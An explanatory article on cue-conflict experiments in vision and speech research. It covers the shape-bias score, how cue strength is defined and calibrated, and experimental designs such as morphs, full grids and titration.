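# Graded cue strength in cue-conflict experiments

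## Cue-conflict experiments and the shape-bias score

A cue-conflict experiment presents a human or machine observer with a stimulus in which two cues point to different answers, and records which cue the observer's answer follows. A *cue* is any feature of the input that carries information about the answer. For example, a cat's outline and the look of its fur are both cues to "cat".

Experimenters build cue conflicts because the cues in ordinary inputs agree. A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so an observer that uses only outlines and one that uses only fur will both answer "cat", and we can't distinguish them by their answers. If the cat's outline is filled with elephant skin instead, the first observer still answers "cat" but the second answers "elephant".

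Psychologists ran cue-conflict experiments on people before anyone ran them on machines. In the 1970s, David Navon drew large letters made of many small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's, and found that people take in the large letter faster than the small ones, as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) recount in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The cues don't both have to be visual. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies the method to vision-language models, which take both images and text, using an image as one cue to a numerical estimate and a piece of text as the other. But cue conflict became a routine test for machines through experiments on shape and texture.

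### The texture-bias experiment

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images with successive layers of small learned filters. The common explanation for their success was that early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole shapes. This did not fit well with findings that CNNs could still classify pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled, and that they did poorly on sketches. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) set out to test whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture.

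The researchers first removed one cue. People and networks both named almost all of the intact photographs, but the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap widened on edge drawings. The networks may have failed because they needed texture, but they had also learned from photographs and might fail on an unfamiliar kind of picture, such as a line drawing, whatever cue they used. A fairer test needed images with the general statistics of photographs in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

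The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as airplane, bear, clock and knife, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. A texture here is an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Animal skin and fur fit this definition, but a single bottle does not, so the "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any image that a network misclassified, so that all four networks in the study classified every source image correctly.

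They then combined the sources by *style transfer*, a technique that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to repaint photographs in the manner of famous paintings. It relies on a CNN that already recognises objects. Each layer of such a network turns an image into a stack of maps, one per filter, recording where and how strongly that filter responds. The maps of a higher layer serve as a description of the picture's content. For its style, the method computes how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole image, which keeps the local patterns and discards their positions. The algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step so as to reduce

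total mismatch = α × (content mismatch with image 1) + β × (style mismatch with image 2).

With a cat photograph as image 1 and elephant skin as image 2, the outcome is a cat-shaped thing with an elephant's hide.

Geirhos and colleagues selected 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairings of 160 shapes with 48 textures, five for each of the 256 combinations of shape category and texture category. They excluded 80 images from the analysis because the shape and texture belonged to the same category (e.g. a bicycle with bicycle texture), which left 1,200 cue-conflict images.

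Ten people saw the whole set. Each trial began with a fixation square, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and then a burst of visual noise meant to cut short further processing in the brain. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds, but the timings in its appendix add up only with 200.) Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The neutral instructions told them to click on the category they saw and guess if unsure, and that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers also showed the images to four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet categories to the same 16.

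Of the human answers that matched either cue, 95.9% matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a standard CNN of the period, the figure was 22.1%. The other three networks also matched the texture more often than the shape. Shape matches made up 42.9% of such answers for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed the same images to new groups of participants, telling some to ignore the textures and others to ignore the shapes. Those told to ignore the textures answered almost exactly as the neutral group had, and those told to ignore the shapes still often gave the shape category, so the human shape bias did not come from guessing what the experimenter wanted. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on *Stylized-ImageNet*, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph was redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted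 the category. Its share of shape answers was 81%. Because the architecture had not changed, they concluded that the texture bias came from the training images rather than the network's design.

Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with milder changes to the training images. They trained ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs with added colour distortion, blur and noise, and cropped the photographs less tightly because tight crops often remove an object's outline. When they also used stronger distortion and longer training, the share of shape answers rose from 19.5% to 62.2%.

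### What the score counts

The number in all these results is the *shape-bias score*. If S is the number of conflict images to which an observer gives the shape category, and T the number to which it gives the texture category, then

shape-bias score = S / (S + T).

The shape-bias score is a *win share*, which here means the number of responses that follow the shape cue divided by the number that follow either shape or texture. A network that scores above 50% is called "shape-biased", and one that scores below 50% is called "texture-biased".

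The shape-bias score excludes answers that match neither cue. If a person or network labels the cat with elephant skin a "bear", the trial doesn't count. Such trials are common. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Hermann and colleagues report the raw counts for their own networks, so the excluded portion can be found by subtraction.

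| ResNet-50 trained by Hermann and colleagues with | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither (dropped) | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| standard crops, plus an edge filter on half the images | 12.8% | 38.9% | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| all the distortions, milder crops, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |

The standard network's 19.5% is therefore calculated from three fifths of the images. In the second row, training with the edge filter raised the score by about five points, mainly because texture answers fell by almost ten points. Shape answers rose only slightly, and most of the lost texture answers were replaced by categories that matched neither cue. Had texture answers stayed at 48.4%, the same gain in shape answers would have brought the score to only 20.9%.

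Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give an invented example in which a model that gives the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% scores 80%, the same as a model that gives them on 80% and 20%, although the first can barely classify the images. In principle, a network could reach a perfect score by getting a few shapes right and giving neither the shape nor the texture on every other image. For this reason, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, report S + T as a share of all conflict images, called *cue accuracy*, next to the score.

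The way the experimenter collects answers also determines which trials count toward the score. Kim and colleagues ran a large set of ImageNet-trained networks on the original conflict images. When the networks could choose among all their categories, they gave an average of 4% shape answers and 21% texture answers. Restricting the choice to the benchmark's own categories raised the averages to 20% and 30%. As a share of shape and texture answers combined, shape answers rose from 16% to 40%, with the same networks and images.

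The score still became the usual measure of shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues applied it to vision-language models by asking each model to pick the option that best described the image. The models scored between 52.9% and 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists 87% for ViT-22B, a very large image classifier, and 99%, slightly above the human score, for Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier.

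### Log-odds and the logistic function

Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing win shares, because they run out at 0 and at 100. A share of 22% can rise by forty points; a share of 96% cannot. The usual remedy is to convert a probability p into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

An even choice has odds of 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Positive values favour the first answer and negative values the second, without limit in either direction. The *logistic function* converts back:

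p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log-odds.

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to about 88%, and log-odds of −2 to about 12%. Raising the log-odds from 2 to 4 increases the probability only from about 88% to 98%. Plotted against x, the function is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

For the shape-bias score p, the odds p / (1 − p) reduce to S / T, the number of shape answers per texture answer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio, so the human score of 95.9% becomes about +3.2, and ResNet-50's 22.1% becomes about −1.3.

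Suppose, for illustration, that re-rendering the conflict images with fainter textures added 2 units in favour of shape for both observers. The human share would rise from 96% to a little over 99%. ResNet-50's would rise from 22% to about 68%, which would change its label from texture-biased to shape-biased even though the network itself had not changed. Experiments would have to determine whether a real change of rendering would shift both observers equally.

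### One mix per image

Adjusting the weights α and β in style transfer is an easy way to make the texture fainter. Gatys and colleagues tried a range of settings with the same photograph and painting. Heavy emphasis on style produced little more than a sheet of texture in which the photograph hardly showed, while heavy emphasis on content kept the photograph clear but matched the style only loosely. Each image in the Geirhos set has one *mix* between these extremes, meaning one pair of strengths at which the two cues appear together, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the mix is even. Kim and colleagues found the two cues unequally recognisable, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the images favour texture.

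A control experiment in the original study gave a hint of this. Geirhos and colleagues made a second set of conflicts by a cruder method, cutting the object's silhouette out of a sheet of texture and leaving the background white. People again favoured shape, but the CNNs' texture bias was weaker. The researchers thought these images harder to interpret, because shape and texture cannot be separated as cleanly in them.

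Wolff and colleagues later used the original images to vary the balance of shape and texture cues deliberately. They blurred the images before giving them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Blur removes fine texture first and preserves coarse outlines. The model's shape-bias score rose steadily with the amount of blur, from 60% on the untouched images to 96% at a blur width of 2.5 pixels, matching the score of humans viewing sharp images. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again, which also removes fine detail, gave 91%. Imagen routinely shrinks its input to the same size, and Wolff and colleagues argue that this step alone can account for its high score, which earlier work had attributed to its generative training. An ordinary ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, reached 80% with a blur width of 3 pixels, about the same score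 as ResNet-50 reached after training on a stylized dataset.

None of these models was trained further between scores. The scores of 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people were also measured at a single mix of cues, so either might be different at another mix.

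## What it means for a cue to be strong

Changing the mix of two cues makes one stronger relative to the other, but "stronger" can mean several things. If someone says that the skin is the stronger cue in an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they might mean that the experimenter rendered the skin heavily and the outline faintly, or that an observer who saw only the skin would easily name the elephant. They might also mean that networks learn skin patterns more readily than outlines, or that this particular observer relies on the skin even when it recognises the outline just as well.

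Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own name. The *dose* is the physical setting the experimenter changes to render a cue more or less strongly, such as the width of a blur or the share of words replaced in a text. *Single-cue evidence* is how strongly a cue shown without its rival moves a given observer towards the answer it indicates. *Availability* is how easily a learner extracts a cue from its inputs, while *predictivity* is how often the cue indicates the right answer in the training data. *Cue weight* is how much a given amount of single-cue evidence counts when both cues are present, which makes it a property of the observer rather than a strength of the cue.

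### Measuring single-cue evidence

An experimenter can set a dose directly but has to measure the evidence it yields, by removing the rival cue and recording the observer's answers. Accuracy is the simplest measure. If the observer is a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer, the experimenter can also calculate the log-odds of the cue's answer, or the *entropy* of the probabilities:

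entropy = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over all possible answers y.

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and it grows as the model spreads its probability over more answers. The three measures can disagree, even when there are only two possible answers:

| Probability given to the cue's answer | Correct? | Log-odds | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | +4.6 | 0.06 |
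| 0.55 | yes | +0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | no | −4.6 | 0.06 |

Accuracy is the same in the first two rows, although the model is nearly certain in one and almost undecided in the other. Entropy is the same in the first and last rows because it measures the model's confidence, not whether its answer agrees with the cue. Log-odds differ across all three rows.

*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used entropy to measure evidence in six vision-language models. Each model had to name the colour of an object, and the researchers varied the difficulty of the image and the text independently. They made the image harder by adding other objects, shrinking the target or partly covering it. They made the text harder by replacing a plain statement that the square is blue with a roundabout one, for example that it has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They then asked each model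 the question with only the image, and again with only the text.

Entropy rose with difficulty in every model, but the same difficulty produced different entropies in different models. For LLaVA-v1.6-7B, entropy rose from about 0.25 on the easiest images to more than 1.5 on the hardest, while Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest entropy of the group at every difficulty. An image at a fixed dose can therefore be a strong cue for one model and a weak cue for another. For their main comparison of the models' choices, Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly from either source alone. This removes confident errors like the one in the last row of the table and makes entropy a better common scale for images and text.

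### Why doubling the dose need not double the evidence

In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence*, Green, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more of a cue always provides more evidence, using the tilt of a small striped patch as the cue. In their first experiment, 12 people saw a high-contrast patch for a tenth of a second and judged whether it leaned clockwise or counterclockwise of a 45-degree line. The tilt ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 degrees.

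The researchers measured performance by d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is the share of clockwise patches that the person called clockwise, and the false-alarm rate is the share of counterclockwise patches that the person called clockwise. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a hit rate of 84% with a false-alarm rate of 16% gives a d′ of about 2. In this experiment d′ was proportional to the tilt, at 0.78 per degree, so doubling the tilt doubled the evidence.

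In the second experiment, 11 other people judged whether a faint patch in visual noise leaned left or right of vertical, at tilts from 7 to 42 degrees. Above 14 degrees, d′ stopped rising and fell slightly, so people judged a patch at 42 degrees no better than one at 14. Accuracy stayed between 69% and 79% across the tilts, so perfect performance can't explain why d′ stopped rising.

The two experiments differed in contrast, noise, reference line and participants as well as in the range of tilts, so the human results alone can't show that the range made the difference. The networks in the same study are more informative because Green and colleagues tested them on both ranges with the same contrasts and noise, after training them on 10,000 patches with tilts of up to 60 degrees. These small networks reproduced both patterns, with d′ rising in a straight line up to 2.8 degrees and staying roughly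 flat over the coarse range. They performed best at about 7 degrees, compared with about 14 for people.

The researchers also looked at the activations the networks used to make their decisions. Small increases in tilt moved the average activations for clockwise and counterclockwise patches further apart without changing the spread around each average. The gap was widest at about 6.5 degrees, then narrowed, and levelled off from 14 degrees. Raising the contrast, a second way to increase the dose of the same cue, increased d′ at every tilt and left the shape of the curve much the same. An experimenter who used only the five tilts from 14 to 42 degrees would therefore vary the dose of the cue with almost no change in the evidence it provides.

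The same dose can also affect observers very differently. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, who object that the original conflict images favour texture, cut photographs into patches and shuffled them, which damages shape but leaves the texture inside each patch intact. With the finer of two grids, people kept 76% of their usual accuracy, while a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28%. Another ResNet-50, trained with a modern recipe, kept 62%, so the difference doesn't come from the architecture alone. These figures show how much the same physical change reduces each observer's accuracy, but they aren't strictly single-cue evidence, because the shuffled photographs still contain colour and texture. The effect of a dose also depends on the material, since mild blur can change which cue wins on documents but not on photographs.

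### Availability and predictivity

Doses and single-cue evidence describe a test on an observer that has finished learning. Why a network learns to use one cue rather than another is a separate question. Researchers have repeatedly found networks that preferred one of two equally predictive cues, or even the less predictive one, so the choice depends on more than how often each cue is right.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced availability to account for these cases. A feature is more available if the network can extract and use it more easily. The researchers built artificial data so that they could vary availability and predictivity separately. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had two hidden features, a "core" feature and a "shortcut". The sign of the core feature matched the class 90% of the time. The researchers varied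 how often the shortcut predicted the class correctly, up to 90%.

They then multiplied each of the two features by its own fixed random pattern and added the results to get an input of 100 numbers. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its pattern by a larger factor. This *amplification* changes how prominent the feature is in the input but not how often it is right.

After training, the researchers tested each network on 900 combinations of feature values that covered the whole range evenly, including combinations in which the two features pointed to different classes. They scored how much more closely the network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature, on a scale from −1 to +1. They called this score "reliance", but it is closer to a win share. For a network that answers correctly whenever the features agree, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the shortcut's win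 share when they disagree. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers subtracted the ideal classifier's score:

shortcut bias = network's score − ideal classifier's score.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

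A simplified mathematical analysis by Hermann and colleagues gives something like an exchange rate between the two properties. It covers wide networks with one hidden layer and relies on several approximations. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the distance of its average value from zero in either class, in standard deviations. A linear network shows no bias towards the more available feature, but a network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, depends more on the feature with the larger product

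a × μ.

A feature's predictivity determines its μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a μ of about 0.52. On this account, the 70% feature overtakes the 90% feature once its amplification is about two and a half times that of the 90% feature.

The researchers also varied availability in images. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made them more accurate on birds whose background indicated the wrong class. This fits Burgert and colleagues' complaint that style transfer spreads the texture cue over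 the whole image, including the area around the object.

Amplification is one way to make a feature available, but there is no agreed general definition of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several proposed definitions, including that a small network can learn the feature, that the feature varies slowly across the input, and that a linear classifier can read it out before training. The paper's experiments use *parity* features. The network receives a string of bits and has to report whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. About half of the positions count, but the network isn't told which. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature gives the right label, and lengthening the string makes the feature less available.

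Even with such an exact setting, how easily a network learned a feature depended on the network and its training. Paren compared a Transformer, the design behind most language models, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. Both reliably learned a 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples. With ten times as many examples, the MLP learned a 22-bit feature. The Transformer did worse with more data when the number of training steps stayed fixed, and it failed on features longer than 10 bits when it never saw the same example twice. In general, the Transformers coped better with unreliable features and the MLPs with long ones. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. But it does show that a feature of a given length can be more available to one learner than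 to another, just as a given tilt in degrees can provide more evidence to one observer than to another.

Availability is also hard to separate from predictivity when researchers measure it instead of setting it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), making a shortcut agree more often with the true label also raised its measured availability. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a similar difficulty inside trained networks, which represent easy features more strongly than hard ones. Even the units that responded most to the hard feature tended to carry a stronger signal about the easy one. A researcher who ranked features by the strength of their internal signals could therefore underrate a feature that the network needs.

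### Weight belongs to the observer

Speech research gives the clearest examples of cue weight. English listeners can tell "b" from "p" by voice onset time, which is the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate, or by the pitch of the voice as the vibration begins. Either cue is enough alone, but Francis, Kaganovich and Driscoll-Huber (2008, *Cue-specific effects of categorization training on the relative weighting of acoustic cues*) note that when listeners hear both, they give more weight to voice onset time than to pitch.

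Weights also differ between listeners. In *Informational masking influences segmental and suprasegmental speech categorization*, listeners judged whether a speaker had said "STUDY music" or "study MUSIC" as the pitch and duration of the words varied. Pitch mattered more for some listeners and duration for others. Everyone heard the same sounds, so the sounds can't explain these differences. The differences were also stable, since listeners' weights in quiet correlated at 0.83 with their weights when a competing talker was in the background.

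But people may respond differently to the doses even when they give a cue the same weight, because some may perceive it less well. *Tailored Perception* found that people with amusia, who have trouble perceiving pitch, gave pitch less weight relative to duration than other listeners did when judging emphasis. Each step in pitch gives these listeners less evidence. If a researcher calculates weight per step, they appear to neglect pitch, although they may be making full use of the evidence they get. Francis and colleagues raise the same possibility for "b" and "p", where one cue may count for more because its values sound further apart. To separate weight from evidence, a researcher has to measure how much evidence each cue gives each listener on its own, and then how much that evidence counts when both cues are present.

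### The unit problem

Psychologists met a version of this difficulty when they studied which attributes people prefer to sort objects by. Imai and Garner (1965), in *Discriminability and Preference for Attributes in Free and Constrained Classification*, let people sort objects into groups as they liked. The attribute people chose depended partly on how easily they could tell its values apart. An experimenter could therefore make people appear to prefer colour to size by choosing very different colours and nearly equal sizes.

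Kaldy and Blaser (2009), in *How to Compare Apples and Oranges*, apply the same reasoning to infants. They argue that nobody can legitimately ask whether infants use shape or colour more than brightness without first controlling how noticeable the changes in each are. The general argument has four steps:

1. To find out which of two cues an observer prefers, an experimenter has to compare them at equal strength. Otherwise a cue may win only because the experimenter made it stronger.
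2. The doses of different cues often share no unit. Blur has a radius in pixels, while word replacement is a percentage of words, and neither scale says whether 3 pixels of blur is more or less than 20% of words replaced.
3. "Equally strong" therefore needs a *calibration*, a rule that places both doses on one scale.
4. There are several reasonable calibrations, and they can disagree about which doses are equal.

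If all four steps hold, a claim that an observer prefers shape to texture is incomplete without the scale on which the two cues were equally strong.

One possible objection to the second step is that some doses can be expressed in a common unit, such as the proportion of the original cue that survives. Burgert and colleagues calculated these proportions for 800 photographs. They measured texture by local variation in brightness and the amount of fine detail, and shape by how well the edges and brightness gradients matched the original's. A Gaussian blur left 0.35 of the texture and 0.66 of the shape. A median filter left about the same amount of texture (0.36) but only 0.51 of the shape.

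A common unit of this kind is useful for comparing filters, but it doesn't establish that half of the shape influences an observer as much as half of the texture. The scores also depend on the formula used. The Gaussian blur and a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while sparing strong edges, both scored 0.74 for preserving shape when it was measured by edges. When it was measured by gradients, the Gaussian blur scored 0.58 and the bilateral filter 0.86. Experimenters who matched the filters by different formulas would therefore disagree about which images had equal amounts of shape.

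A second calibration matches the cues by how well people recognise them. Kim, Lee and colleagues found the original conflict images unbalanced and built a new set of 6,000 images from categories in which either shape or texture is especially distinctive. They asked 88 people to identify the cues in both sets and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture on the original images, and 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on the new ones.

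The new images were also much easier for CNNs, but Kim and colleagues report that the networks named the shape correctly 46% of the time and the texture 63%. People, by contrast, agreed more about the shapes than the textures. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, so the sizes of the two gaps can't be compared. But because the gaps run in opposite directions, making the textures clearer until people agreed equally about both cues would probably widen the gap for the networks.

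The third calibration uses the model's own single-cue score, such as the entropies that Zhang and colleagues measured. This accounts for how each cue affects the model being tested, but it may be circular to calibrate a model on its own scores. Because the same image yields different evidence in different models, images that are balanced for one will often be unbalanced for another. An experimenter comparing two models therefore usually can't show them the same images and also give them the same evidence.

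Even when cue strength is measured by the observer's own response, the result can depend on which response is measured. Kaldy and Blaser (2005) matched visual patterns so that five-month-old infants could detect them equally well, then showed the patterns in competition. The infants preferred the ones that differed in spatial frequency, the fineness of the pattern. Kaldy and Blaser concluded that the patterns differed in salience even though they were equally detectable. Someone who defined strength as detectability could instead describe the same result as a preference for spatial frequency between equally strong cues.

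## Experimental designs that vary cue strength

An experimenter can vary the strengths of two cues together, vary one at a time, test every combination, or adjust one until the cues balance. These four designs differ in how much testing they require and how much the experimenter can learn about the observer.

A simple model makes the comparison exact. Call the cues A and B, and let a and c be their doses, each running from 0 (the cue is absent) to 1 (full strength). Suppose that

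log-odds of following A = b + wA·a − wB·c.

The bias b is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the doses, such as a habit of clicking on "cat". The weights wA and wB measure how much the log-odds change as each dose goes from 0 to 1. They depend on what the experimenter defines as full strength, so a larger wA than wB isn't evidence of a preference for A.

The model also assumes that the cues *add*, meaning that a given increase in a shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the value of c. A design identifies the three unknowns if only one set of values for them fits its results.

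### Morphs

A *morph* has a single setting, m, which strengthens A as it weakens B. The experimenter starts from a full-strength version of each cue, makes a series of images between them, shows the series in random order and records how often the observer follows A at each step. With a = m and c = 1 − m, the model becomes

log-odds = (wA + wB)·m + (b − wB).

This is a straight line, so the experimenter obtains a slope and an intercept, however many steps the series has. Two numbers can't fix three unknowns. Let A be a cat's outline and B elephant skin, and suppose that the slope is 6 and the intercept −3. Any of these invented observers would produce that line:

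| wA (outline) | wB (skin) | b | Follows outline halfway along the morph | Follows outline with both cues at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | +2 | 50% | 12% |

The observers behave identically at every step of the morph, but very differently when a clear outline is combined with heavy skin, a combination the morph doesn't contain. If the experimenter assumes that b is zero, only the middle row remains. Anyone who infers relative weights from a morph's balance point needs an assumption like this.

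Style transfer makes morphs of roughly this kind. The method of Gatys and colleagues has a content weight α and a style weight β, but multiplying both by the same number doesn't change which image minimises the total mismatch, so the only effective setting is their ratio.

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet with a faster method, adaptive instance normalisation. One network turns a photograph into feature maps. The method rescales each map to the average and spread of the matching map from the style picture, and a second network turns the maps back into an image. A setting s, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the rescaling goes in:

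maps used = (1 − s) × original maps + s × rescaled maps.

Neither method moves from a pure texture cue to a pure shape cue. At s = 0 the cat has its own fur, so shape and texture both indicate "cat". Lowering s fades the elephant skin, sharpens the cat's outline and restores its fur, and any of these changes could increase the share of shape answers.

No one seems to have published an experiment that renders the conflict images at several stylisation strengths and plots the shape-bias score against strength. Gatys and colleagues showed images made with a range of ratios of content weight to style weight (α/β), but they judged the images by eye. The closest experiment is the blur series by Wolff and colleagues, which weakens the texture of finished images.

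In *Cross-category material interpolation and binocular material fusion*, Sun and Fleming (2025) measured a related scale for blends of two materials. They made morphs between 12 pairs of real materials, such as moss and fur, in 49 steps from 2% to 98%. Their algorithm describes each material by the responses of VGG19, a network trained to recognise objects. It finds blends between the two descriptions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. Both endpoints are textures, so the morphs don't set texture against shape, but they do test whether equal steps in the blend look equal.

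In the first experiment, 29 people saw each blend between its two source materials and moved a slider to show which it resembled more. Their ratings followed the morph weight closely (correlation 0.95) but covered only about 77% of its range. Coverage was 98% for moss and fur and about 60% for pairs such as glass and cellophane. Sun and Fleming note that an earlier study, which used a different method and different images, found nonlinear scales for most of its eight participants.

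People then adjusted a blend until it looked halfway between the two materials. Their settings differed from the algorithm's 50% point by an average of 8.8 percentage points, ranging from 2.6 to 16.9 across pairs. The gap tended to be larger for pairs that differed more in contrast. An experimenter who treats the 50% blend as an even mix would therefore favor one material, by an amount that varies from pair to pair.

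### One-sided degradation

In *one-sided degradation*, the experimenter leaves one cue intact and weakens the other in steps. Suppose that the elephant skin stays at full strength (c = 1) while the outline fades. The model then gives

log-odds = wA·a + (b − wB),

and the slope is the outline's weight on its own. A second series keeps the outline intact (a = 1) and fades the skin:

log-odds = (b + wA) − wB·c.

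The slope of this line gives wB. Adding wB to the intercept of the first line gives b, so the two series together determine all three unknowns. The first series alone would distinguish the three observers in the table, because their slopes would be 5, 3 and 1.

In practice, few treatments weaken only one cue. Burgert and colleagues' measurements show that blur removes part of the shape along with the texture. Increasing the blur therefore weakens both cues to some extent, and the slope across a blur series reflects a mixture of their weights. The experimenter can check for this by applying the same blur to images that contain only the supposedly intact cue.

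The two series also recover the correct values only if the cues add. Suppose instead that the true log-odds contain an extra term d·a·c, which matters only when both cues are present. With the skin fixed at full strength, the extra term is d·a and looks like additional weight on the outline. With the outline fixed at full strength, it is d·c and looks like reduced weight on the skin. Both series are still straight lines, so the additive model fits them perfectly but gives wA + d, wB − d and b − d instead of wA, wB and b.

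At any other mix, the log-odds that this fitted model predicts are wrong by

d·(1 − a)·(1 − c).

The error is zero whenever either cue is at full strength, and it grows as both cues weaken. Every mix in both series has at least one cue at full strength, so more trials or finer steps along the same two series can't reveal the error.

### Full grids

A *full grid* combines every dose of A with every dose of B. To test whether the cues add, the experimenter picks two doses of each and calculates how much the log-odds rise when the outline goes from faint to clear, once with faint skin and once with heavy skin. If the cues add, the two rises are equal apart from chance variation. With the extra term, they differ by d times the change in a times the change in c.

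This comparison works even if the log-odds don't follow a straight line in either dose. A straight line would describe tilt badly, because Green and colleagues found that people's sensitivity to tilt stopped improving beyond 14 degrees. If the two cues add, the rise in log-odds between any two tilts should still be the same at every strength of the rival cue.

The same rise in log-odds is a smaller rise in percentage points near 100% than near 50%, so cues that add perfectly in log-odds can appear to interfere with each other when an experimenter compares percentages.

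Testing whether two cues add takes at least four mixes. An experimenter who has already run two one-sided series needs only one more mix, with both cues weakened. A larger grid shows where on the scale the cues stop adding, but it takes more mixes. With six doses of each cue, a morph needs 6 mixes, two one-sided series need 11 because they share one, and a grid needs 36. A grid of this size is easy to run on a vision-language model, and researchers have done so, but it would make a long session for a person.

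The psychologist Dominic Massaro used a grid to study how people combine the speech they hear with the speech they see. In a typical experiment, a synthetic voice changes from "ba" to "da" in five steps, and the lip movements of an animated face do the same. Participants receive all 25 combinations of voice and face, mixed in random order with the five voices alone and the five faces alone. They report the syllable after each of the 35 stimuli. Massaro called this the *expanded factorial design*.

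In this design, each cue ranges from clear evidence for one answer, through ambiguity, to clear evidence for the other, so the same grid contains agreements, conflicts and cases in which only one cue is informative. Unlike an ordinary grid, it also includes ten single-cue stimuli, which make it possible to measure each cue's evidence for the same person, in the same session and with the same response buttons. Zhang and colleagues' test of vision-language models has a similar layout.

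### Titration

*Titration* takes its name from the chemist's practice of adding one solution to another until they neutralise each other. The experimenter fixes B, then adjusts A until the observer follows each cue equally often. One simple procedure is:

1. Fix the skin at a chosen dose and start with a clear outline.
2. After each answer that follows the outline, make the outline one step fainter.
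3. After each answer that follows the skin, make it one step clearer.
4. Continue until the dose moves back and forth around one value, and average the last reversals.

At that value the log-odds are zero, so the model gives

balancing dose of A = (wB·c − b) / wA.

Repeating the procedure at several doses of B produces a line with slope wB/wA and intercept −b/wA. Because these are ratios, titration shows how much A balances each added unit of B but leaves the absolute weights unknown. Observers with weights of 6 and 6 or 1 and 1 balance at the same doses if neither has a bias, although the stronger weights produce much more consistent choices away from the balance point. The advantages of titration are that most trials fall near the balance point and that it doesn't depend on the logistic shape of the curve.

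The classic experiment used herring gulls, which roll stray eggs back into the nest. The ethologists Gerard Baerends and Jaap Kruijt placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the returning gull retrieved first. Gulls generally favour larger eggs, so the experimenters could use size to measure the effect of other features. If a gull chose a speckled dummy over a plain one of the same size, they could offer larger plain dummies until the preference disappeared. If it disappeared when the plain dummy was a fifth longer, for example, then speckles affected that gull's choice as much as a one-fifth increase in length.

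Many gulls also favoured one side of the nest, regardless of which egg was there. This side preference corresponds to b in the model, and the experimenters could likewise titrate it by enlarging the egg on the less favoured side. Without that step, they could have mistaken a side preference for a preference for speckles.

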